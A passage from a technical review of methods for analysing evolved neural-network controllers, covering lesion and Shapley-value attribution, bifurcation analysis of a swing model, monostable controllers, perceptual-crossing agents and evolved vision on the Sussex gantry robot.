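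A standard clustering algorithm then groups the neurons by these numbers, with each neuron's rate measured relative to the others in its network. In the 50 networks, Dunn labelled the groups fast, slow and trap. The final step is to find combinations of labels that occur in at least two networks, such as a fast neuron with a slow one, which Dunn calls motifs. The motifs agreed with Dunn's earlier classification by eye for 48 of the 50 networks.

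The method was more useful on a second set of 86 recurrent networks with three to five neurons, tuned to respond to changes in concentration. Dunn's earlier mathematical analysis had covered only the three-neuron networks. In all 86, the sensory neuron excited the output neuron directly and also inhibited it through at least one slower interneuron. The direct path carries the current concentration and the slow path carries a slightly older one, so their difference shows whether the concentration is rising or falling. The analysis took two days, while Dunn's had taken several weeks.

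Some of the difference in speed arose because the simulation gave the sensory neuron the stimulus one time step before the others. Dunn removed this delay, left out the output neurons and two networks that were hard to fit, and recovered the same motifs in all but two of the remaining networks. The method also depends on the analyst's judgement, because Dunn merged some clusters by hand before combining them. The agreement on 48 networks shows that the method reproduces one person's reading of the recordings, but it is not independent evidence that the reading is correct.

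### Why single lesions mislead

An ablation experiment removes a neuron or connection and measures how much performance drops. If two neurons can each do the same job, removing either one alone has no effect, so both appear useless. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a ten-neuron network with this kind of redundancy in *Who Does What?*. Single lesions missed the importance of three neurons that backed each other up. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance was no better, since it gave a high value to a neuron that had no significant influence.

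Their solution was to lesion several neurons at once, in many combinations, and to find the contributions that best predict the results. Let $m_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and let $p_m$ be the network's performance relative to the undamaged network. The algorithm looks for contributions $c_i$ and a function $f$ that never decreases, such that

$$p_m\approx f\Big(\sum_i m_i c_i\Big).$$

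The algorithm starts from random contributions, fits $f$ to them, adjusts the contributions to suit the new $f$, and repeats both steps until the error stops falling. For the ten-neuron network, 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations were enough for the fit. The predictions for a test set of 230 combinations correlated with actual performance at 0.998.

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin then tried the method on three evolved controllers of a kind they already understood in outline. The controllers came from the work described in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999), in which simulated agents search for food. In each network, a single command neuron switches the agent between very different modes of behaviour. The method assigned this neuron a high contribution in all three networks. It assigned the motor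 neurons almost none in the agent that could sense its own position, but a substantial share in the other two, whose memory relied on feedback from those neurons. The predicted effects of 100 lesion combinations correlated with the actual effects at between 0.992 and 0.9999.

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) uses a fuller version of the approach, called functional contribution analysis. This method predicted the effects of multiple lesions in evolved controllers significantly better than single lesions did. The paper also applies it to individual connections to find a controller's main functional backbone.

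But a single weighted sum cannot represent every kind of redundancy. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 form one pathway, neurons 3 and 4 form a backup, and either pathway is enough on its own. Then $c_1+c_2$ and $c_3+c_4$ must both be larger than $c_1+c_3$ and $c_2+c_4$, because the last two combinations leave neither pathway complete. This is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total.

### Shapley values

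Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, avoided this problem by taking a formula from game theory. The Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its members according to what each adds. Here the members are neurons, and the winnings $v(S)$ are the network's performance when only the neurons in the set $S$ are intact. As Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, explain, the value of neuron $i$ is the average of what it adds over all $n!$ orders in which one could restore the neurons:

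$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where $S_i(R)$ is the set of neurons that come before $i$ in the order $R$. The values add up to the performance of the intact network if a network with no neurons scores zero. A neuron that never makes a difference gets zero, and interchangeable neurons get equal values.

For a three-neuron example, let C be a motor neuron with a self-weight of 6 and a bias of $-4$. Neurons A and B are always on, and each excites C with weight 2. The network scores 1 if C switches on and 0 otherwise. C switches on when its input plus bias is above $-2.585$. With A or B alone the total is $-2$, so either is enough, but with neither it is $-4$ and C stays off. Only one neuron makes the difference in each order:

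| Order of restoring neurons | Neuron that raises the score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. Single lesions would give 1 for C and 0 for both A and B.

The threshold explains why one exciting neuron is enough and when it would stop being enough, but these values do not. If both weights fall from 2 to 1, the total is $-2$ with both A and B and $-3$ with only one of them, and $-3$ is in the bistable range. The values then depend on when the experimenter lesions the network. If C is off at the start, it needs both A and B to switch on, and all three neurons have a value of 1/3. If the experimenter waits until C is on, either A or B is enough to keep it on, and the values go back to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

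The kind of lesion matters too. Silencing a neuron that is usually on removes its steady input to other neurons as well as its signal, so some researchers instead randomize the neuron's firing while keeping its average rate the same.

Keinan and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a model of the lamprey's swimming circuit and on data from cats in which researchers had temporarily deactivated brain regions by cooling. Testing every combination becomes impractical in larger networks, since ten neurons have 1,024 combinations but a hundred connections have $2^{100}$. One solution is to train a predictor on a sample of combinations and use it to estimate the rest, as Kaufman and colleagues did with ablation data from living nematodes. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) describes more efficient variants for evolved foraging controllers with up to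 100 elements.

### From contributions to mechanisms

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single lesions with Shapley values on a 19-neuron network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. By Shapley value, however, neuron 0 ranked as the most influential neuron, which the paper attributed to the self-connection. The connection from input neuron $-4$ to neuron 0 had a large negative Shapley value.

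The wiring and the recorded activity explain this. Neuron 0 stands for "no action", and its self-connection is inhibitory. Neuron $-4$ excites it, so when the self-connection is removed, neuron 0 outcompetes the other output neurons and the agent freezes. If the connection from neuron $-4$ is also removed, neuron 0 never becomes active enough to win. The second lesion therefore reverses the damage from the first, an effect neuroscientists have also seen in cats and people.

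In an idealized version of this pair, performance is 0 when the input connection is intact and the self-connection is missing, and 1 otherwise. Averaging over the two possible orders gives a Shapley value of $+\tfrac12$ for the self-connection and $-\tfrac12$ for the input connection. The self-connection therefore looks essential and the input connection harmful, yet removing both leaves performance unchanged. A part can thus have a high Shapley value only because it counteracts a problem that another part causes.

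Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that the single lesions that most reduced the score tended to be those that most disturbed the correlations between neurons. This agreement would have given an analyst false confidence in the single-lesion ranking. They treat a Shapley value as a guide to which parts to examine, and say that it does not reveal what a neuron computes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to modern deep networks, where a unit can contribute to thousands of output pixels or words at once.

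The two kinds of analysis work best together in a study of counting. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved agents that had to stand still on food for an exact number of time steps and close their mouths on the last one. One agent, which waited seven steps, had ten neurons and 100 connections. They disrupted combinations of these connections only while the agent stood on food, so that the lesions would not affect its ability to find food. They then used Shapley values to identify a subnetwork of four neurons.

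The sensor readings do not change while the agent waits, so the task itself clamps the input. The recorded firing shows how the subnetwork counts. The food sensors excite neuron 4, which keeps the mouth open and excites neuron 7. Neuron 7 accumulates this input and fires on the sixth step, silencing neuron 4. The mouth then closes on the seventh step, and the agent eats and moves on.

Saggie-Wexler and colleagues also tested whether the accumulation was necessary by removing only the neurons' ability to carry voltage from one time step to the next. Neuron 7 contributed most in this test, although accumulation changed its firing in only about 3% of the time steps in the agent's life. An analyst who looked only for frequent effects on firing would have overlooked it.

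Unlike the contribution scores, the mechanism leads to a numerical prediction. Neuron 7 keeps 43% of its voltage from one step to the next, so with a constant input $u$ its voltage follows

$$V(t)=0.43\,V(t-1)+u,$$

and it fires when $V$ exceeds 0.05. If the voltage starts from zero on the third step, it reaches $1.615u$ on the fifth and $1.694u$ on the sixth. To fire on the sixth step and not before, the neuron needs an input between about 0.0295 and 0.0310. A 5% increase from anywhere in that range would make it fire one step early, and the agent would close its mouth too soon and get no food.

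## Studies of the network coupled to its body and environment

Clamping, ablation and simplification all start from the network, which is the wrong place to start for agents whose rhythm or choice exists only while the network is driving a body. The reflexive walker was one such agent, since its neuron could not oscillate alone. Later work found the same dependence on the body in agents that track objects, seek light or look for one another, but a much simpler model shows it most clearly.

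### A swing with a one-variable controller

Thorniley and Husbands introduced a simulated child on a swing in 2013, and Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, analysed its bifurcations. The swing is a rigid, massless rod hanging from a pivot. The agent is a mass on a spring at the end of the rod, so it can move towards the pivot or away from it. Five equations describe the whole system:

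$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\theta &= \omega\\
\dot\omega &= -\frac{g}{1+r}\sin\theta - b\,\omega\\
\dot r &= v\\
\dot v &= \frac{u}{1+r^2} + g\cos\theta + (1+r)\,\omega^2 - k\,r - c\,v\\
\dot u &= \varphi\,\big(A\tanh(\rho v) - u\big)
\end{aligned}$$

A dot means rate of change. The swing's angle from vertical is $\theta$ and its angular velocity is $\omega$. The agent's distance from the pivot is $1+r$, which changes at rate $v$. The controller is the single variable $u$, which responds to $v$ with strength $A$ and pushes the agent along the rod. Pak and colleagues set the other parameters to $g=9.81$, $b=0.3$, $k=100$, $c=20$, $\rho=2$ and $\varphi=20$. They list these as fixed values and describe no evolutionary search, so the controller is best treated as a minimal model rather than an evolved one. The model also simplifies the mechanics by omitting the term $-2v\omega/(1+r)$, which appears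 in the second line of the full equation for a pendulum of changing length.

If an experimenter clamps $v$, the controller moves to $A\tanh(\rho v)$ and stays there. This happens at every value of $A$, so the isolated controller has one attractor, no rhythm and no bifurcations.

The coupled system has all of these. As $A$ increases, it passes through three regimes that Thorniley and Husbands had identified. The swing comes to rest at low $A$, goes back and forth with fixed amplitude and period at intermediate values, and moves chaotically at high values, looping over the top at varying speeds. Pak and colleagues followed the resting equilibrium numerically as $A$ increased and found that it loses stability in a Hopf bifurcation.

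One can locate this bifurcation by hand. At rest, the agent's weight stretches the spring to $r=g/k\approx0.098$. Small movements of the swing affect the agent only through $\omega^2$ and $\cos\theta$, which barely change near the vertical. That leaves three variables, $r$, $v$ and $u$, whose growth rates $\lambda$ satisfy

$$\lambda^3+(c+\varphi)\lambda^2+(c\varphi+k-\beta\varphi\rho A)\lambda+k\varphi=0, \qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+r^2}\approx0.99.$$

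A pair of purely imaginary rates appears when the coefficients of $\lambda^2$ and $\lambda$ multiply to give the constant term, which happens at

$$A=\frac{c}{\beta\varphi\rho}\left(\varphi+\frac{k}{c+\varphi}\right)\approx11.4.$$

When $A$ reaches its critical value of 11.4, the agent starts to bob up and down about once every 0.89 seconds. The critical value depends on the spring's stiffness $k$ and damping $c$ as well as the controller's parameters. Halving the damping lowers it to about 5.9, so a controller with $A=8$, which would leave the agent still at the original damping, would make it bob.

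Pak and colleagues identify the Hopf bifurcation with the onset of swinging, but the equations suggest that a swing starting almost at rest will not get going until $A$ is somewhat higher. A swing hanging exactly vertical stays there however much the agent bobs, and friction damps any slight motion until the bobbing is strong enough to pump the swing.

At larger $A$, Pak and colleagues found a period-doubling bifurcation, beyond which the trajectory takes two rounds of the old cycle to close. Further doublings lead to chaos. A second limit cycle, in which the swing goes all the way round, appears at the same point as the first doubling. Pak and colleagues note that further numerical checks or analytical work would strengthen this part of the account.

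They then spread the controller and the body variable $v$ along a line, as if each were a strip of tissue. Every point on the controller's strip follows the old equation and also exchanges activity with its neighbours:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=K\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}+\varphi\,\big(A\tanh(\rho v)-u\big).$$

Here $x$ is the position along the strip and $K$ sets how quickly activity spreads. The state of the controller is now a curve instead of one number, so the state space has infinitely many dimensions. Part of the strip may also change its behaviour while another part does not, which makes it hard to name one value of $A$ at which the system changes. Pak and colleagues therefore measured the frequency spectrum of the swing's angular velocity and mapped how it varied with $A$ and $K$. Measuring a different quantity might put the boundaries elsewhere. Their statement that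 bifurcations are not well defined for such systems is too strong, because bifurcation theory covers many equations of this type, although applying it takes far more work than for five variables.

The maps still show that faster spreading delayed both swinging and chaos, because activity drained away to the ends of the strip, where Pak and colleagues had fixed it at zero. The effect was much the same when the point that drives the body was moved closer to one end. A list of connection strengths would not include either of these distances.

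### One network in two bodies

Evolution can also produce a network that behaves differently in different bodies. Izquierdo and Buhrmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network Evolved for Two Qualitatively Different Tasks*, evolved one small, fully connected circuit to walk by driving a leg in one body and to perform chemotaxis, steering towards the source of a chemical, in another. The weights were the same in both bodies, and no signal indicated which body the circuit was in.

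The one-neuron walker shows how this is possible. Its leg swings forwards when the neuron is on, and the rising sensor reading then switches the neuron off. The same neuron can also control a cart on a straight track. The sensor measures how far the cart is to the right of the midpoint, and an output above one half drives the cart left. If the neuron is off at the midpoint, the cart moves right, the rising sensor reading inhibits the neuron further, and the cart continues to the right-hand end. If the neuron is on at the midpoint, the cart goes to the left-hand end instead.

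The walker has a limit cycle, whereas the cart has two resting places and no oscillation. The neuron's phase portrait at any fixed sensor reading is the same in both bodies. Even with the portraits for every sensor reading, an analyst could not predict the behaviour without knowing how the motor output changes the next reading.

Williams and Beer (2013) changed only a network's motor system between tasks, and Agmon and Beer (2014) changed only an agent's sensors. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, kept both the same. Their agent sensed with the same seven rays as the circle-catching agents in both of its tasks. In one it had to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines, and in the other it had to balance a pole attached to its centre.

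They first checked that the tasks were different. Agents evolved only to balance the pole did no better than random networks at catching circles, and agents evolved only for circles and lines were only slightly better than random networks at balancing. Each task alone needed at least two interneurons. Two were also enough for both tasks together, so an agent that did both with two must have used both interneurons for each task. The best such agent scored 95.8% on circles and lines and 95.4% on the pole.

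When Candadai and Izquierdo clamped the network's inputs, they found no separate mode for each task. At every input they tested from either task, the network had exactly one attractor, a stable equilibrium. The positions of these equilibria partly overlapped between tasks. During one phase of circle-catching and one phase of pole-balancing, the interneurons' inputs and outputs and the motor outputs almost exactly matched, even though the agent was holding a circle on an outermost ray in the first and keeping a pole near the centre of its view in the second.

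The agent's earlier movements explain the difference, because they brought the circle to the edge of its view and the pole to the middle. In both tasks it had evolved to keep an object lined up with a single ray, and after those movements the same activity in the interneurons and motor neurons worked for both. A researcher who recorded only those neurons during the shared phase could not tell which task the agent was doing. Recording the sensory neurons would identify the task immediately, so the result applies to only part of the network. It also comes from one agent, and the match lasts for only part of each trial.

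### Controllers with a single resting state

According to *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, evolved controllers often have only one attractor when isolated from the body and environment. This is surprising when the agent has to switch between two behaviours, because the obvious approach is to give each behaviour its own attractor. In *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*, Buckley, Fine and colleagues (2008) tested whether separate attractors are necessary.

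Buckley and colleagues' agent had to approach a series of lights using one light sensor. From time to time the sensor switched between the front and back of the agent's body without any signal. The agent could not reverse, so it needed a different way of steering for each sensor position. Buckley and colleagues first tried networks with no internal state. In 70 evolutionary runs, none of these got beyond the preliminary task, in which the sensor stayed at the front.

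Of 50 runs with ordinary four-neuron CTRNNs, three produced agents that could do the full task. Without input, each of these three networks had two stable equilibria. When Buckley and colleagues cut off the light during a trial, the network settled at one equilibrium if the sensor was at the front and at the other if it was at the back. These results suggest that the task requires two attractors, but they do not prove it.

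Buckley and colleagues then made it unlikely that a network would have two attractors. Their networks used $\tanh$ in place of the sigmoid, so a network with every bias set to zero is center-crossing and has an equilibrium at which all states are zero. The search rejected any network in which this equilibrium was unstable. This rule does not exclude other attractors further away, so they also started the finished networks from many random states. Two of the 50 runs succeeded, and both networks returned to the same equilibrium from every state tested. Both were also stable when the input was held constant at any value in the range that the agents normally encountered.

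These monostable agents still behaved in two ways. Their neural states followed one bundle of trajectories when the sensor was in front and another when it was behind, both within the same basin of attraction. When the sensor moves, the agent's old steering takes it away from the light and the sensor readings become unusual. This input pushes a bistable network's state into the other basin, but it pushes a monostable network's state onto the other bundle, where the readings that result from the new behaviour keep it.

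Such a network can retain information only while its transients last or its surroundings renew them. In this experiment, the transients could be quite long, because the search allowed time constants up to $e^5\approx148$ time units, while each light was present for 40 to 60. A neuron with the longest time constant and no self-connection would keep 71% of a displacement after 50 time units without input. A task with longer gaps between useful signals might need two attractors, and Buckley and colleagues suggest calling such tasks "attractor hungry".

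They repeated the experiment with ten neurons and added a third group of networks, which had zero biases but did not have to be stable. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Type of network (50 runs each) | Successful | Of these, stayed in one basin during trials | Of these, had one attractor without input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Zero biases | 22 | 12 | 1 |
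| Zero biases and stable at zero | 30 | 27 | 24 |

The stable networks did clearly better than the unconstrained ones. Their lead over the networks with zero biases, 30 successes against 22, could easily be due to chance. Even without constraints, half of the successful controllers used a single basin, compared with none of the three successful ones with four neurons. Only three of those seven single-basin controllers had a single attractor when isolated, so counting attractors in the isolated network would often have overstated how many the agent used.

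Fernandez-Leon (2011), in *Evolving cognitive-behavioural dependencies in situated agents for behavioural robustness*, compared how well agents with monostable and bistable controllers cope with disturbance. The controllers were classified by their stable states without input. The agents had to approach one type of object and avoid another while Fernandez-Leon disturbed their sensors and motors and mutated their networks, among other changes. The monostable agents tended to perform better. According to the thesis *Behavioural robustness and the distributed mechanisms hypothesis*, their advantage was statistically significant but small, and it appeared under most types of disturbance.

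A plausible reason is that a bistable controller can get stuck. Bistability protects a memory from brief noise, but it also preserves an error if the noise is strong enough to cause one. For example, an unwanted input of 0.5 that lasts 20 time constants switches on the neuron with self-weight 6 and bias $-3$, which then stays on after the input ends. With a self-weight of 3, the neuron would drift back to its only resting state.

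A controller of this kind need not be neural. Johnson, Philippides and Husbands (2016), in *Active Shape Discrimination with Compliant Bodies as Reservoir Computers*, replaced the network in Beer's circle and diamond task with a simulated web of masses, springs and dampers. The springs are passive, and a very simple readout of their movement steers the agent. Without input, the damped web normally comes to rest, so it can retain earlier sensor readings only in vibrations that have not yet died away. This fits Mirolli's finding that the task requires little internal memory. It also means that success on the task is poor evidence for any particular neural mechanism.

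### Agents that have to find each other

When two agents interact, each one is part of the other's environment. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, studied this using perceptual crossing, a task psychologists first used with people. Two agents move around a ring 600 units long, where each can encounter the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the other agent's movements at a constant distance. All three produce the same sensor signal. Only the other agent can sense the encounter in return, so an agent has to find it by noticing what happens after contact.

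Earlier simulations used a sensor that was either on or off. This gives an analyst two phase portraits with nothing in between, whereas a bifurcation analysis follows the equilibria while a parameter changes smoothly. Merritt and colleagues therefore made the sensor reading $s$ depend continuously on the distance $d$ to the nearest object:

$$s(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{8(d-1)}}.$$

They also halved the simulation's time step, because most agents from preliminary runs with the coarser step had evolved to suit the simulator's errors and failed when tested with a finer step.

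Merritt and colleagues evolved networks of two, three and four neurons, with 100 runs for each size. To stop agents from using the shadow or the fixed object as a landmark, they left each of these out of some trials. Thirty-four networks scored above 0.99. They retested all 300 final networks from 36,000 starting positions, with a finer time step and trials twice as long, and 26 remained above 0.99. In 18 of these "robust circuits", the two agents crossed a few times and then stayed close together. In the other eight, the agents kept crossing throughout the trial.

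The detailed analysis covers one three-neuron circuit that crosses perpetually. With the sensor off, the network has one stable equilibrium, which moves the agent steadily in one direction. With the sensor fully on, it has two stable equilibria, but the agent only approaches the one that moves it in the opposite direction. Between these extremes, a limit cycle appears through a Hopf bifurcation at a sensor reading of 0.12 and disappears at a reading that Merritt and colleagues give as 0.54 in one place and 0.58 in another.

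The network's limit cycle does not cause the agent to move back and forth across its partner, though it appears to. By the sensor formula, the limit cycle exists only at distances between about 0.97 and 1.25 units. An agent approaching a stationary object at its usual speed, about 0.4, crosses this band in 0.7 time units, and no neuron's time constant could evolve below 1. The network therefore has no time to complete a cycle, at least on first contact. Merritt and colleagues reached the same conclusion by plotting the network's state during encounters. They also checked all 26 circuits and found limit cycles in four of the eight perpetual crossers and in four of the other 18. Since the remaining four perpetual crossers had no limit cycle, perpetual crossing does not require one.

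The crossing continues because the sensor keeps switching on and off. On contact, the agent turns round and loses contact. The sensor then turns off, the network moves back towards its first equilibrium, and the agent returns. The network never settles at either equilibrium because the agent's movement keeps changing which one attracts it, much as the leg's movement did in the reflexive walker. The agent stays with a fixed object for about three turns before moving on, and with a shadow for fewer. With another agent that is doing the same thing, the exchange continues indefinitely. Merritt and colleagues therefore conclude that non-equilibrium dynamics sustain the interaction.

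"Non-equilibrium" here describes each network relative to its own equilibria. The two agents together have at least seven variables, three for each network and one for the distance between them, and steady mutual crossing could be a limit cycle or a more complicated attractor in that larger space. Merritt and colleagues did not map that space or derive from the weights why the pattern breaks down with a fixed object, so their account meets the test of derivation better for the single network than for the interaction.

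Two further experiments tested the agents with unfamiliar partners. When Merritt and colleagues paired different robust circuits, the average score was 0.78 for three-neuron circuits and 0.84 for four-neuron ones, where 0.5 means the agents found each other no better than chance. Most pairs either worked well or failed. One pair scored 1.0, but only 0.67 when the agents swapped sides. Neither limit cycles nor crossing style predicted which pairs would work, and similarity between the networks' parameters was at best a weak predictor.

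The other experiment used a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed rate and could not sense anything. The analysed agent stayed with the decoy at many combinations of frequency and amplitude, though not at those typical of the agent itself. The agent stays with anything whose movement keeps turning its sensor on and off at suitable moments, so it does not strictly detect that its partner is responding to it. During evolution, only the other agent moved in this way.

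### Reading behaviour from the weights

A network's weights, biases and time constants are enough to work out its phase portrait at every fixed input and to rule out some behaviours, such as a rhythm in an isolated one-variable controller. They do not determine which inputs will arrive, or how quickly, because that depends on how the body responds to the network's output. *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2013) uses the term "sensorimotor habitat" for the set of trajectories an agent can take once its internal dynamics are coupled to its surroundings. A full mathematical description of this set may be infeasible even for a small agent, so analysts usually approximate it from phase portraits at fixed inputs.

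Analysing the network alone can miss a capacity that the agent has or suggest a mechanism that it does not use. From the weights alone, the monostable light-seekers seem unable to store a mode of behaviour, although they have two modes. The perceptual crosser seems to have a built-in rhythm for crossing, although it does not use that rhythm. To avoid such errors, an analyst also needs the equations of the body and surroundings, or at least recordings of the inputs that the agent receives while it behaves. The same applies to trained recurrent networks that control an agent.

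*Predicting Adaptive Behavior in the Environment from Central Nervous System Dynamics* (2008) applies dynamical-systems analysis to a model of an animal moving through a simulated environment. The internal parameters of the model's pattern generator were fixed and had not been evolved. The coupled system settled into one of two limit cycles. In one, the model kept moving forward, and in the other, it stopped making progress while its pattern generator kept cycling.

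## Evolved vision on physical robots and the cues it used

The coupled agents discussed so far were simulated, so their analysts had exact equations for the body and surroundings. Nobody has such equations for a camera in a real room, where light changes and reflects off the walls. In 1994, teams in Lausanne and at Sussex reported the first neural controllers evolved on physical robots. The Sussex robot used vision, and in *Seeing The Light*, Harvey and colleagues traced the behaviour of two of its best controllers to a couple of small patches in the camera image.

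### The gantry robot

The robot is a cylinder 15 cm across that hangs from a frame called a gantry. Motors move the robot along two axes at up to 20 cm per second. Its camera points down at a tilted mirror, and turning the mirror changes the direction the robot faces. The camera receives real light, but the robot's two wheels are simulated. The controller sets the wheel speeds, and a computer converts them into movements of the gantry and mirror. This conversion gives the robot momentum when it travels but not when it turns. Harvey and colleagues did not test a controller on a wheeled robot.

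The camera produced an image of 64 by 64 pixels, but the controller received only three numbers from it. Each number, on a scale from 0 to 15, was the average of 25 pixels scattered over a circular patch of the image. The sizes and positions of the patches evolved together with the network.

The network was not a CTRNN. Each unit added up its excitatory inputs and a random number between $-0.1$ and 0.1, halved the total, and limited the result to between 0 and 1. Inhibition worked as a veto, in which a unit whose excitatory inputs added up to more than 0.75 silenced the excitatory output of every unit its inhibitory connections reached. All connections had the same strength and delay, so evolution changed the network by adding and removing units and connections.

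The population contained 30 controllers, and testing one generation took about an hour and a half. Each controller had four trials of about 25 seconds, and its score was the worst of the four.

### From a white wall to a triangle

The tasks became harder in stages. The robot first had to approach a strip of white paper 150 cm wide on a dark wall. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. Harvey and colleagues then watched a random population, picked one controller that behaved differently when the paper was in view, and made a new population from copies of it. Two runs from this new population produced very good controllers in fewer than ten generations. A software error had switched off the touch sensors, so these robots had to avoid the walls by vision alone.

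The next target was only 22 cm wide. Starting from the twelfth generation of the first task, evolution took six more generations to produce a controller that reached it reliably. This controller also worked with random starting positions, targets in other places, and smaller targets of different shapes. When the researchers replaced the paper with a white cylinder and pushed it around, the robot followed it. A comparison run that skipped the wide target took 15 generations, and its best controllers did much worse on these additional tests. Harvey and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they had too few runs for a statistical comparison.

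In the last task, a white rectangle and a white isosceles triangle, each 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, hung on the same wall. The score increased as the robot approached the triangle, with triple credit close to it and a penalty close to the rectangle. After about 15 generations, or just under a day of testing, some controllers approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions. Harvey and colleagues present these results as drawings of the robot's path and give no scores, so it is hard to judge how often the best controllers failed.

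### What the controllers responded to

The controller that followed the moving cylinder used two of its three patches. When patch 1 was bright, the robot drove straight ahead. When both patches were dark, it turned on the spot. When patch 1 was dark and patch 2 fairly bright, it moved in a circle of medium radius, which Harvey and colleagues consider particularly important for its smooth tracking. The software error had turned one touch input into a source of random noise, which the evolved network used to drive the turning.

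The controller for the triangle also used two patches, but it depended on their combination:

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | Turns on the spot |
| Bright | Dark | Turns |
| Bright | Bright | Turns |
| Dark | Bright | Drives straight ahead |

Two patches can distinguish a slanted edge from a vertical one, as a simplified example shows. If the patches are treated as points, with patch 2 aimed horizontally and patch 1 aimed 12° above it in the same direction, they fall $100\tan12^\circ\approx21.3$ cm apart on a wall 1 m away. As the robot turns, both points sweep sideways across the wall and cross a vertical edge at the same moment, so the rectangle never makes patch 2 bright while patch 1 is dark.

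Each side of the triangle slopes inwards by 10.5 cm over its height of 29.5 cm. Between the heights of the two points, the edge therefore moves sideways by

$$21.3\times\frac{10.5}{29.5}\approx7.6\ \text{cm},$$

which is about 4.3° as seen from the robot. Within this band of directions, patch 2 is on the triangle and patch 1 is on the dark wall beside it, so the robot drives forwards. The mirror turned in steps of 3.75°, so at least one step falls inside the band. The width of the band stays the same as the robot gets closer, because the distance between the points shrinks in proportion.

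Beyond about 1.4 m, however, the upper point passes over the top of both shapes. The rectangle can then also leave patch 1 dark and patch 2 bright, so the rule no longer separates the two shapes. The evolved controller made a similar mistake, often heading for the edge of the rectangle at first. When the rectangle filled more of the robot's view, both patches became bright and the robot turned away towards the triangle. The triangle could also brighten both patches as the robot approached it, but a slight turn darkened patch 1 again, so the robot continued almost on course.

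This requires much less than recognizing a triangle. A robot guided by the idealized pair of patches would also move towards a white rectangle too short to reach the upper point, and would never move straight towards an upside-down triangle. The network doesn't need to combine three sides into a shape. *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines* (Cliff and Noble, 1997) uses evolved vision systems as examples in which internal representations of what is seen are difficult to identify.

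### Changed light, shapes and positions

The veto makes these controllers sensitive to overall brightness. To drive the robot straight at the triangle, the network must silence one motor unit, which it can do only while the inputs to the vetoing unit total more than 0.75. In dimmer light, a total just above this threshold could fall below it, and the robot would turn instead.

Harvey and colleagues did see controllers fail when the light changed, although they were not testing this prediction. Controllers that evolved by day worked poorly under artificial light at night, and vice versa. Each controller's test lasted only about three minutes, so evolution had not exposed any of them to slow changes in daylight. The team then screened the gantry from daylight and planned to vary the lighting within each trial. Later Sussex controllers, evolved in simulation to tell a triangle from a square,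 worked on the gantry under extremely noisy conditions, so the task does not require such fragile solutions.

Some controllers failed in another way because they had come to rely on features of the room as well as the target. When they started from new positions or had to follow the cylinder, they tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls. The best tracker passed the same tests, but the researchers only analysed why afterwards, so its success did not confirm a prediction. They also started the triangle controller from many positions near the far wall, and it behaved much as before. They describe no trials with a short rectangle or an inverted triangle, which would have tested their explanation of its choice most directly.

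### Attractors for a sighted robot

In *Circle in the round*, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1995) applied the idea of state-space attractors to evolved robots with vision. Harvey and colleagues describe the approach as identifying the main feedback loops and visual pathways in the active part of the network, then working out how the arrangement of the visual sensors couples that network to its surroundings.

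A circular arena with uniform walls makes such an analysis easier, because what a robot sees there depends on only two numbers. One is its distance $r$ from the centre, and the other is the angle $\phi$ between its heading and the direction of the centre. If the robot moves at speed $v$ and turns anticlockwise at rate $\omega$, they change according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-v\cos\phi, \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt}=\omega+\frac{v}{r}\sin\phi.$$

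A robot that circles the centre keeps both numbers constant, with $\phi=-90^\circ$ and $r=v/\omega$, so its circular path is a single equilibrium point in this plane. If the turning rate is fixed, the equilibrium is not an attractor, because a robot that starts elsewhere circles another point. Vision can make it an attractor by making the robot turn less sharply as its heading swings towards the centre, provided the turning rate does not fall too steeply with distance. This description omits the network's internal state, which is reasonable if the network settles much faster than the robot moves.

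Two earlier Sussex papers on simulated robots show how the group dealt with unused units and noise. In one, *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992), robots with two light sensors evolved to reach the centre of a circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. The best controller had 15 units. Deleting units that had no outgoing connections, stayed inactive or served only touch left 11. Some units that had started as touch inputs were kept because they now relayed visual signals.

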